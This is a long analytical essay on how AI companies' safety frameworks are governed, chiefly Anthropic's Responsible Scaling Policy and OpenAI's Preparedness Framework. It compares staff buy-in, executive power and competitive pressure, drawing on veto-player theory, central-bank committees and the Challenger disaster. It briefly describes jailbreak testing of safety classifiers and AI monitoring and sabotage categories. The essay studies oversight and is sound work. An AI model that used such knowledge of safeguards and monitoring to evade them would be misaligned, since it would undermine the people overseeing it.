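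People who joined a small start-up out of fear of AI might defend its safety policy more fiercely than people who joined to sell software after it had become one of the world's most valuable private companies. This is a guess, and the newcomers may care just as much. A written policy could help by telling people who never met the founders what the company expects of them. But the policy would then be making up for a lack of the shared belief that Joseph was counting on to protect it.

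### What would show that buy-in helps

Asking staff whether they find the policy reasonable wouldn't show whether it works, because they might say yes to a policy that requires nothing of them. Researchers would have to measure how well the safeguards work separately from how much staff like them.

Researchers could test the filters by giving the same skilled attackers a fixed amount of time against several systems and counting the successful jailbreaks. They could then compare filters that the responsible teams had helped to plan with similar ones that management had imposed. Some of Anthropic's competitors also run classifiers against biological weapons, so researchers could compare companies too, though differences in money and skill would make the results harder to interpret. If imposed filters resisted attacks just as well, staff agreement would look much less important.

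Early drafts of a company's safety goals would help outsiders tell whether staff agreement led to better work or just an easier target. Suppose a safety team proposes that filters should stop 95% of a standard set of attacks, then settles for 80% after talking to engineers, who reach 80% on time. Consultation has improved the safeguard only if the engineers would have fallen short of 80% when ordered to reach 95%. Anthropic has promised to grade its progress on its current safety goals in public. Outsiders can use those grades to see whether it met the goals, but they would need the drafts to know whether it had lowered them first.

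People who believe in a rule's purpose should notice dangers that the rule doesn't mention. To test this, Anthropic could also publish how many gaps its employees reported without being asked, which departments they worked in, and how long each gap had existed. The missing filters on the contractor platforms would count against the company because they went uncorrected for eleven months, though its decision to search the old conversations and publish the failure would count in its favour.

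Amodei and Olah believe the policy reaches every team. A simpler way to check this, suggested by a commenter on the founders' conversation, is to ask employees which results would make the company stop, what it would then have to do, and whether the policy has ever affected their own work. A sales manager's account of a deal that the policy changed would be better evidence than more praise from a founder.

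## The case that executives and competitors, not staff agreement, set the terms

The two previous arguments both treat staff agreement as important, whether it weakens policies or strengthens them. On a third view, staff matter much less, because chief executives and boards decide how strict a safety framework will be and loosen it when they think rivals leave them little choice. The head of product may well agree with them, but the policy would have changed even without that agreement.

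Two kinds of evidence support this view: the companies' own rules about who decides, and the reasons their leaders give for changing course.

### Who decides at Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's safety policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No department has a part in that decision. The trust must be consulted but can't block a change, which is a little odd because it can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument about rivals' models. On paper, the board could change the policy to remove that veto after only consulting the trust.

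The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees whether the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy. The officer could therefore settle many disputes between product and safety teams. But the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, and the officer's veto is weaker if the chief executive can do both.

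Other employees can comment on draft Risk Reports. They can also flag a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like, and the board gets quarterly updates on reports of breaches. But this reporting procedure covers only breaches, so neither a researcher who thinks a new version is too weak nor a product manager who thinks it's too strict can use it to stop a change that the board has properly approved.

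The board makes the final decision on the policy, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that the trust can elect and remove a majority of them. The trustees are independent of management and investors and own no part of the company, according to Anthropic (2026). The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei sits on the board and Daniela Amodei chairs it.

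The filing also creates a class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes "only on certain limited matters". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, this is the nearest thing to a formal staff veto at any of these companies, since the founders would need the employees' support. But this power concerns control of the trust, and it pools all employees, so a single department such as sales has no vote of its own on a safety rule.

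### Who decides at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the leadership can "approve or reject". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group's members serve one-year terms, so the leadership could soon drop an adviser who kept recommending delays, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this.

OpenAI's group does decide some things itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These early decisions matter because a model that the framework doesn't cover never reaches the later steps. The group again only makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework itself.

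In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It lists who may propose changes: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and "executive leadership". The legal department runs the process with "relevant internal stakeholders". Material changes then go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The framework doesn't name anyone who must approve a change.

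The heads of product and sales aren't on that list by title. They might count as executive leadership, or the lawyers might consult them as stakeholders. Either role would let them influence the text without giving them the right to block it.

It is harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind, which leaves the release of a model past a threshold to an unspecified "governance function". Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, product managers were among the experts who might help assess a model's risks, but a leadership team decided whether to release the model.

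None of these documents gives product or commercial staff a veto. A product executive could sit on one of the bodies involved, such as OpenAI's cross-functional advisory group, but would be one member among several.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic gives the fullest version of the argument for loosening a policy because of rivals. It says the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company can't make the world safe by controlling its own models. If a careful company pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, it falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concludes that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

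Anthropic argues that a pause could hurt the public as well as the company. This is a stronger claim than saying a pause is expensive, because a company might decide to lose money for the sake of safety.

Some invented numbers show when that would be true. Suppose a careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's models add 6. If the careful company pauses, its 2 points disappear. But the rival may win its customers, hire its engineers and move faster, so that the rival's models add 9 points. The total then rises from 8 to 9, and the pause does harm. If the rival's models add only 7 points after the pause, the total falls to 7 and the pause helps.

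So the argument depends on how much worse rivals would behave if the careful company stopped, and on how much good that company does by staying at the front. Anthropic doesn't estimate either in its policy. It concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore loosened its promise because it expected a race, before that race had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

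Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they don't think it settles everything. They think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed governments or other companies to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptably high but defends releasing the model won't get the same reaction. They also think that if nobody can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, although they recognise the politics are difficult.

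Williams and Freund object that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They think such promises would be fairly easy to make. Competition doesn't explain their absence well, because a board vote takes little time and a staffing minimum wouldn't force the company to hold back a model. Executives may have wanted to keep their freedom, or department heads may have objected to a fixed claim on their budgets, but no public record shows which.

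Another danger is that every company will use this argument, since each can think of itself as the careful one. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Competition would then loosen policies even at companies whose staff had not asked for changes.

### Where the money comes in

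Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, but has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Most of that money will have to come from future sales or new investors. A safeguard that delays a major model by six months therefore threatens the sales and investment Anthropic needs to pay for its computing power.

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to do much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's safety policy treats a very similar ability as one of its most dangerous thresholds. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to reach a point at which, by its own account, the whole industry should be taking much stronger precautions.

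He found little sign that Anthropic would hold back on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants its other proposals for slowing AI development to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

Financial pressure can come from sources other than shareholders' votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many Anthropic issues. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh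 the public good and the interests of people its conduct affects as well as profit.

The founders' power does depend on their agreement. If most of them can't agree how to vote their special share, its votes are split the same way as the public shareholders' votes. A deadlock among seven people who care about safety would therefore give their votes to investors who may care mainly about returns. The trust would still choose most of the board, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on this arrangement.

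All this makes it harder for Anthropic's leaders to blame investors if they weaken the policy, because investors can't order them to do it. The leaders can still weaken it because they decide they need the revenue, and employees who own shares may be glad if they do.

Competition doesn't decide every case, either. In 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models even though its written policy didn't require it to. This explanation therefore has to allow for leaders using their freedom to do more than a policy requires, as well as to loosen it.

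### Vetoes that appear in no charter

People who think staff agreement matters can reasonably reply that organisation charts don't show informal vetoes. Staff with no written right to stop a decision may still be able to make it fail by refusing to do the work, doing it slowly, leaving, or complaining in public. Nobody would write this power into a charter, so its absence from the charter proves little.

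The strength of an informal veto depends largely on how hard the person would be to replace. A company can probably cope if one account manager who hates the new filters resigns, but it may not be able to train its next model if the twenty people who know how to do it leave together. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days.

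Parts of Anthropic's policy suggest that orders from the top aren't always enough. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly as a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and staff. It also promises to try not to lower a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. If departments reliably followed the chief executive's orders, the company would have less need for the risk of public embarrassment to keep them on schedule. But the chief executive may be the one who needs the pressure, for example when a safety project competes with a launch for the same engineers.

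Anthropic has also given its employees some means of resisting. It shares full Risk Reports with at least 200 of them and doesn't use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Someone who has read the full report can point out if the public version omits something important. The full version had gone to all staff with regular clearance until July 2026, when Anthropic reduced the number of people entitled to it, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

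These rights mostly help people who want the company to be more careful. A product manager who wants a looser rule can instead show the chief executive a sales forecast, or point to a customer about to leave for a competitor.

The idea of informal vetoes is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. A weaker policy can be attributed to pressure from commercial staff, and an unchanged one to resistance from safety staff. Testing the idea would require evidence that somebody resisted and that a decision-maker changed course as a result. Memos, meeting notes or a chief executive's later account of a dropped plan might provide it.

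### Approvals that companies skipped

Written powers can also be weaker than they look. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that some of them had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

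Keach Hagey described another case in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that the directors learned of the test in India when an employee mentioned it to one of them.

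In both episodes, a rule already existed and somebody acted without the approval it required. Product staff were not bargaining over its wording. This fits the view that the people in charge of launches matter more than general agreement among staff. But it is also a reason not to rely too much on formal powers. If a safety board with a written right to approve a release can be left out, a department without any written rights might still get its way.

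Both cases date from before OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, and Microsoft ran the Indian test, so they don't show that anyone has bypassed the current Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders would have little need to bypass the group, since they can lawfully overrule it or decide without it.

### What each explanation predicts

If executives and competition determine safety policies, the policies are likely to loosen soon after a rival gains ground, or when a model nears a threshold that would delay its release. Companies with very different staff should make similar changes at around the same time. If staff bargaining weakens the policies, the timing should depend more on internal events, such as a reorganisation that gives product managers a larger say, and the changes should vary with how much each company's leaders depend on staff consent.

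The explanations also differ on which rules should be weakened. Competition should weaken rules that hold back a model while rivals release theirs, but it gives a company much less reason to drop a rule that only annoys its employees. For example, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour, including by its own staff. Researchers might well dislike this monitoring, and if they had an effective veto, one might expect the plan to be vague or missing from the policy, but it is there and fairly specific. This is modest evidence that staff don't block whatever they dislike, though many of them may think the monitoring is sensible.

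If the buy-in explanation is right and employees can protect a policy, leaders should fail when they try to weaken a rule that most staff care about, even when competition is fierce. If executives set the terms, a new chief executive should be able to change the policy substantially with the same staff in place.

New laws offer another test because they bind competitors too. If fear of rivals keeps a company's policy weak, the company should accept stricter rules once its rivals have to follow them. If its own departments are the obstacle, they should resist a legal requirement as much as a voluntary one, since both create the same extra work for them.

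Early evidence from OpenAI's two frameworks suggests that outside rules have widened the range of risks the company addresses, whatever its departments thought. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The later framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, includes "harmful manipulation". It also covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, whereas the earlier one covered thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and has set no detailed risk tiers for it, so the wider scope hasn't yet brought equally demanding safeguards.

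The explanations will often be hard to tell apart, because a sales director who objects to a safeguard is likely to say that a competitor will ship first. The chief executive may find this convincing, or may give in to keep the peace, and will probably cite competition in public either way. Cases where leaders and staff wanted different things would be the most informative. If a board loosened a policy over the objections of most of the company's researchers, that would be strong evidence that executives set the terms. There would be strong evidence against this view if leaders abandoned a change after staff protested, despite having publicly called it necessary to keep up with rivals.

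## What research on group decisions predicts

Disputes between an AI company's leaders and its staff over safety rules seldom become public. Researchers know much more about other groups in which several people must agree before a policy can change, such as parliaments, central banks, engineering committees and small groups of students. Some of these resemble an AI company more than others do.

### Veto players

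In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis compares countries by who has to agree before a law can change. These veto players are the president, the House and the Senate in the United States, and the parties in a governing coalition in much of Western Europe. Each accepts a proposal only if it prefers it to the existing law. The proposals that all of them would accept form the "winset" of the status quo. When the winset is small, nobody can change the law much, which Tsebelis calls policy stability. Stability is greatest when there are many veto players, their views are far apart, and each is united internally.

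A stable policy can be good or bad. Tsebelis argues that governments with many veto players keep budget deficits roughly where they already are, high in Italy and low in Switzerland or Germany. Some economists had blamed such governments for causing deficits. A country with a single veto player can change policy abruptly, though it doesn't have to.

Who writes the proposal also matters. A veto player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose the option in the winset it likes best. This advantage grows with the size of the winset and disappears when no change is possible.

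These veto players get their power from a constitution or from a place in a coalition. Departments at AI companies have no such formal power, so applying the theory to them means assuming that each can block a proposal informally.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company rates possible safety policies from 0 (no policy) to 10 (the strictest policy anyone there can think of). Product staff want a 3, research staff a 5 and safety staff an 8. Each group prefers policies closer to its own number and will accept any proposal it likes at least as much as the current policy. A proposal passes only if all three groups accept it.

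| Situation | Policy now | Wishes of product, research and safety staff | What all three accept | What a majority would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy yet | 0 | 3, 5, 8 | 0 to 6 | 5 |
| Policy in place | 6 | 3, 5, 8 | only 6 | 5 |
| Risk grows | 6 | 5, 8, 10 | only 6 | 8 |
| Costs grow | 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 4 to 6 | 4 |

The majority's choice is always the middle wish, because at least two of the three groups prefer it to any alternative.

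When there is no policy, product staff will accept anything up to 6, since 6 is as far from their preferred 3 as 0 is. The other groups will accept higher numbers, so product staff set the limit. The drafter can choose anything within that limit, so product staff would propose 3, research staff 5 and safety staff 6. If the safety team drafts the policy, consensus therefore produces a stricter one than a majority vote would.

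Suppose the company adopts the policy at 6. Product and research staff would like to loosen it, but safety staff refuse. Safety staff would like to tighten it, but the other two groups refuse. Requiring consensus therefore keeps the policy at 6, although a majority would cut it to 5.

Then the danger grows, perhaps because a new model turns out to be good at hacking, and everyone wants more protection than before. Product staff now want a 5, which is still less than the existing 6, so they block any increase, although the other two groups would vote for 8. Most of the people bound by the policy now think it is too weak, even though its text hasn't changed.

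If costs grow instead, even safety staff may come to think that a 6 is too strict. All three groups would then accept a cut. Product or research staff would propose 4, and safety staff would propose 5.

In the last two rows, the policy is easier to loosen than to tighten because it starts at 6, not because consensus generally favors loosening. A policy of 6 is closer to the strictest group's original wish than to the laxest group's, so if all the groups come to want laxer policies, it is soon stricter than any of them wants. If the company had started at 4, the results would be reversed. Growing risk would let all three groups agree on anything up to 6, and growing costs would change nothing.

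Consensus can also make a temporary change last. Suppose the company cuts its policy to 4 while costs are high, and the wishes then return to 3, 5 and 8. The policy stays at 4 because product staff won't agree to raise it. A brief scare can also leave the policy stricter. If it pushed the wishes to 7, 9 and 10, safety staff could win agreement to an 8, then block any cut after everyone else had calmed down.

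The examples so far assume that the existing policy survives if talks fail. Tsebelis notes that, strictly, people compare a proposal with the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. Suppose the company's board has ruled that no model may ship until the departments agree on a policy, and that everyone regards this as equivalent to a 10. With the original wishes of 3, 5 and 8, safety staff would now reject anything below 6, because they would rather wait. Product staff would propose 6 and safety staff would propose 8. In the earlier case, where failure meant having no policy, the same people would have settled between 3 and 6.

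So consensus makes a policy slow to change. Whether that weakens the policy depends on how strict it is at the start and what happens when people can't agree. If a company starts with a lax policy and releases models unless people agree not to, the policy will probably stay too lax as models become more dangerous. A company that starts with a strict policy and can't release a model without agreement may stay stricter than most of its staff would choose.

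Real bargaining is messier, because people within a department disagree and a safety framework has several features that departments can trade. Product staff might accept a lower capability threshold in return for more discretion over safeguards, which could allow a deal where the single scale shows deadlock. Under the looser kind of consensus, where only a strong objection can block a proposal, a group may accept a small change that it would rather not have.

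### One decider or several

Interest-rate decisions are a good test of whether groups decide more slowly than individuals, because central banks face the same sort of decision month after month. Until 2010 the governor of the Bank of Israel set the country's rate. The governor had to consult an advisory committee, but appointed all its members and could reject their advice. A new law then gave the decision to a committee of six, which votes by simple majority, with an extra vote for the governor in a tie.

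Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2016), in *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking*, compared 190 decisions by the governors before the law took effect with 67 by the committee afterwards. The governors left the rate unchanged 40% of the time, compared with 72% for the committee. The committee's changes also varied less in size, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.47.

A change of governor can't explain this, because Stanley Fischer held the post before and after the switch to a committee. He left the rate unchanged in 44% of his decisions when he had sole authority and in 62% once he shared it. Economic conditions are a more plausible explanation, since inflation had been very volatile in the earlier years. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni therefore estimated what a single governor would have done given the inflation and unemployment the committee faced, and what the committee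 would have done given the single governor's conditions. They concluded that economic conditions accounted for only part of the difference. They warn that the comparison of Fischer's two periods rests on few decisions, and that the first period included the financial crisis. They also say they can't tell from their results whether the extra caution benefited Israelis.

The formal voting rule may matter less than the customs around it. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) tested four models of committee decision-making against interest rate decisions from the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden, the United States and the euro area. In the first model the chair dictates the decision, in the second the chair controls which proposals come to a vote, in the third a simple majority decides, and in the fourth, the consensus model, a change needs more support than a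 bare majority. The consensus model fitted best at all five banks, although several of them formally decide by simple majority.

In that model, members first decide by majority whether the rate should go up or down. They then vote on one small step after another until a step fails to win the larger majority. This creates a range of rates that the committee leaves unchanged, and the range widens as the required majority grows. After a large enough shock, the committee changes the rate but stops short of the one its middle member prefers. If a safety framework worked the same way, an alarming test result would lead the company to tighten its rules, but by less than the typical decision-maker thought necessary.

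These results make informal vetoes more believable. People with equal votes and a bare-majority rule seem to give weight to colleagues they could outvote. But Riboni and Ruge-Murcia inferred this custom from the pattern of decisions, and a committee might also leave policy unchanged for reasons that none of the four models includes.

On paper, AI companies look more like the Bank of Israel before 2010. At OpenAI, for example, an advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership can reject them. If the company works that way in practice, the Israeli evidence suggests its policy should change fairly often and sometimes by a lot. A safety policy that quickly became stricter or looser would be a sign that one person or a small group was in charge.

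A committee that sets interest rates too low or too high can change them a month later, but a company that releases a model's weights too early can't get them back.

### The power to write the draft

Chief executives at AI companies usually have the final say, but the Federal Reserve's record suggests that their departments' views may still matter. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) found that no chair, however forceful or respected, could move far from the view of the median committee member. This was true even though, as they note, the committee always adopts the policy its chair proposes, with limited dissent.

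Both things can be true if chairs work out what will pass before they propose it. *The Role of the Chairman*, a study of monetary policy committees, explains that losing a vote could damage the credibility of the chair and the committee, so the chair offers only proposals that can win a clear majority. *Voting in Central Banks* (2016) compares models with records from the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. In one model, the chair proposes a policy that she knows a supermajority will accept.

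An AI company's chief executive might likewise get every proposal through by first quietly dropping whatever the head of research disliked. Critics of consensus suspect this kind of compromise in advance, and there is reasonable evidence that it happens at central banks.

This effect is probably weaker in companies. A Federal Reserve chair can't dismiss a colleague who votes the wrong way, but a chief executive can usually replace a head of product, though perhaps not the few researchers who know how to train the largest models.

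The worked example also suggests that the choice of drafter matters most when a company has no policy yet. At that stage, it determined whether the company adopted a 3 or a 6. Once the company had a 6, no amendment could have passed, whoever drafted it. A safety team that drafts a company's first framework may therefore have more influence then than at any later point.

### How long agreement takes

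A study of internet standards suggests how commercial interests affect a consensus process. The Internet Engineering Task Force is a voluntary body that writes many of the technical rules computers use to communicate over the internet. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which has no exact definition but requires the agreement of well over 51% of active participants. Each group's chair judges whether the group has reached it.

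In the early 1990s, academics and government researchers still had a large role in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). As the internet became a business, companies sent more people, and some had products that a standard could help or hurt. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) examined 2,601 proposals from 1993 to 2003 to see whether companies' growing involvement slowed decisions. He estimated each group's commercial presence from the email addresses on its mailing list.

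Technical problems were also getting harder, which could have caused delay by itself. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared how much the commercial presence slowed standards with how much it slowed documents that the same groups publish without endorsing as standards. Those documents go through the same review, but companies have much less reason to fight over them.

A standard took 774 days on average, and each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. Proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe interprets this as a sign that people outside industry were less able or less willing to make concessions.

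His theoretical model helps explain when such delay is wasteful. Some delay is useful because designs improve while the committee argues. The search goes on too long only if members have private reasons to prefer different designs and can't easily compensate one another. Departments in an AI company can have such conflicting interests, since a safeguard that helps one may make another miss its launch date. But compensation is easier within a company, because an executive can give the product team more engineers or a later deadline in exchange for its support. The companies in the task force had nobody above them who could arrange that.

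So the eight-month figure probably overstates how much departments within one company would slow each other down. The task force more closely resembles negotiations between AI companies over shared rules, where the participants are rivals and no one can give orders.

Simcoe measured how long committees took and didn't try to measure whether the final standards were worse. In his model, committees that fight for longer hold out for better proposals, although he adds that this advantage could be slight if satisfying everyone spoils the design. His study is therefore evidence that the need for agreement slows decisions, but it provides little evidence on whether it weakens them. For a safety rule, though, delay alone can do harm. If a company has no rule on hacking and releases a model every two months, an extra eight months of talks means four more models released without a rule.

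### What groups fail to discuss

Models of vetoes usually assume that each participant knows what a policy would do. In practice, the relevant facts are spread among several people, so a group can reach a poor decision even when no one blocks a better one.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had a profile of sixteen facts. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. The remaining facts were neutral.

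In eighteen of the groups, every student read all the facts, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other thirty-eight, each student saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the four students together still had all the facts and the researchers had told them that the others in their group might know things they didn't.

Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake it should have corrected. In the groups whose facts had been arranged to favour candidate B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus offer two reasons. A fact that all four people have read is more likely to come up than a fact that only one has read, and people tend to mention whatever supports the choice they already prefer. All seven groups that chose A had begun with at least two students who favoured it.

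Something similar could happen when a company reviews a model. Everyone in the room knows the launch date, the rival's latest product and how smoothly the previous release went. Perhaps only one tester knows that the model came close to finishing a dangerous laboratory task when given more time. If the tester doesn't bring it up, or mentions it once and the others move on, the group may approve the model in good faith.

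The students were doing a one-off exercise with nothing at stake, and nobody had a recognised speciality. A company's testers write reports, and colleagues know whom to ask about biology or security, which should help. The contrast between 83% and 18% supports giving everyone the full evidence before the meeting. The experiment also didn't compare a group that needs agreement with a boss who decides alone. A boss who hears only from a few department heads could miss the same facts.

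Open disagreement may bring more of those facts out. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a similar hiring problem. Groups did better when their members disagreed at the outset. Stasser and Titus had expected the same result but didn't find it. When they arranged the facts so that a group's members would split between the two weaker candidates, only 12% of the groups chose the best one.

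Other experiments built disagreement into the procedure. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups work on a business case. Some groups used devil's advocacy, in which part of the group attacks the plan the rest have made. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which one side draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. The consensus groups talked until they agreed, with nobody assigned to object. Judges rated the assumptions and plans from the groups with built-in conflict more highly than those from the consensus groups, but the members of the conflict groups were less satisfied.

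Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked into why by comparing each group's recommendations with the average of what its members had produced individually. Groups that used either form of structured conflict did significantly better than that average. Consensus groups did no better than it, so their discussion added little to what a typical member could do alone.

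If consensus makes people happier with worse decisions, that would support both the critics and the defenders of staff agreement at AI companies, but the evidence about happiness is shaky. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the experiment with a computerised business game, using sixteen groups of students and eight groups of managers. This time the people who had argued were more satisfied than those who had sought consensus. The groups that debated rival plans also invested more in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking. This is limited evidence about the quality of decisions, because only two groups of managers used each method and heavy investment isn't always wise. It does suggest that a company can't count on consensus to win people's goodwill.

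Research on real management teams also points to a trade-off. In two samples of top management teams, *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) found that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on how well the managers accepted them.

In these experiments, though, "consensus" was a way of holding a discussion. An AI company could appoint someone to criticize every draft of its safety policy and still require all its departments to accept the final text. The findings are evidence of the risks of meetings that avoid disagreement, but weaker evidence of what happens when a product team can veto a rule.

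### Drift under an unchanged rule

Consensus may protect a policy's wording while people gradually apply it more leniently. The best-known study of this kind of drift concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) describes how people at NASA repeatedly saw evidence of problems with the seals and came to regard them as acceptable, a process she calls the normalization of deviance.

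Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and each time engineers investigated and tried to fix the problem. For example, they added a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle kept coming back safely, so the repairs seemed to work. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* says that a second ring had held whenever the first one let gas through, and that NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Vaughan says in the same programme that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Reviewers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, so they did not notice how far they had moved from the original standard.

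Before the last flight, engineers warned that the weather was too cold. They didn't have enough data to convince managers that launching would be unsafe, and the launch went ahead. In effect, the default was to fly, and the people with doubts had to prove their case.

Until Vaughan's book came out, the dominant explanation for the Challenger launch was groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts for the sake of harmony, according to Astronomy magazine. Another common explanation was that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, explains that Vaughan found staff had followed the rules and procedures, and that nobody had understood the danger and taken the chance anyway. The case is quite different from Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the approval it needed.

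An AI company could drift in the same way under a policy that requires risks to be "low". Testers see a slightly worrying result, the company releases the model, and nothing terrible happens. The next time, a slightly more worrying result looks normal. This drift can happen without anyone bargaining for a weaker rule, even among staff who believe in the policy.

A rigid text may even encourage drift. Tsebelis argues that judges and officials become more independent when lawmakers can't agree on a new law to overrule them. Their equivalent in an AI company is whoever interprets the safety framework. If product staff can't get a 6 amended to a 5, they have good reason to ask that person for a generous reading of the 6. This extrapolates from governments to companies, but it suggests that outsiders should worry most about interpretation when a policy is hard to amend.

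Like an AI company, NASA in the 1980s had a demanding launch schedule, a complex technology that nobody fully understood, and specialists who had to persuade managers. The differences mostly make matters worse for AI. Successive shuttle flights used much the same design, so engineers could learn at least something about the next flight from a safe landing, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked. NASA's engineers could also inspect the booster O-rings for scorching after each flight, but an AI company may never find out that one of its models came close to helping somebody build a weapon.

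The Challenger study has a common weakness, which is that it starts from a disaster. NASA accepted many other risks that never killed anyone, and some of those decisions may have looked just as careless at the time. Vaughan's later preface describes a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. This makes Challenger look less like a fluke, but both losses happened at the same agency.

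This kind of drift can happen while a safety framework's wording stays the same, so comparing published versions won't reveal it. An outsider would need to compare the test results for every model a company had cleared under the same wording, to see whether it had accepted more alarming results over time.

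## What Anthropic's revisions show, 2023 to 2026

A policy's wording shows deliberate changes but not drift. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ends with a changelog that explains most of the revisions. The table sorts the main revisions by whether they made the policy stricter or looser in its thresholds, safeguards, the firmness of its promises or the discretion it leaves to the company.

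| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Less frequent tests; fewer fixed rules for testing; wider exception for rivals' behaviour |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders |
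| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; public safety goals; new category for sabotage by AI | No general promise to pause; security against state-level theft only recommended; higher threshold for AI research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Harder-to-meet reading of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Direction unclear: new wording for the novel weapons threshold | Direction unclear |
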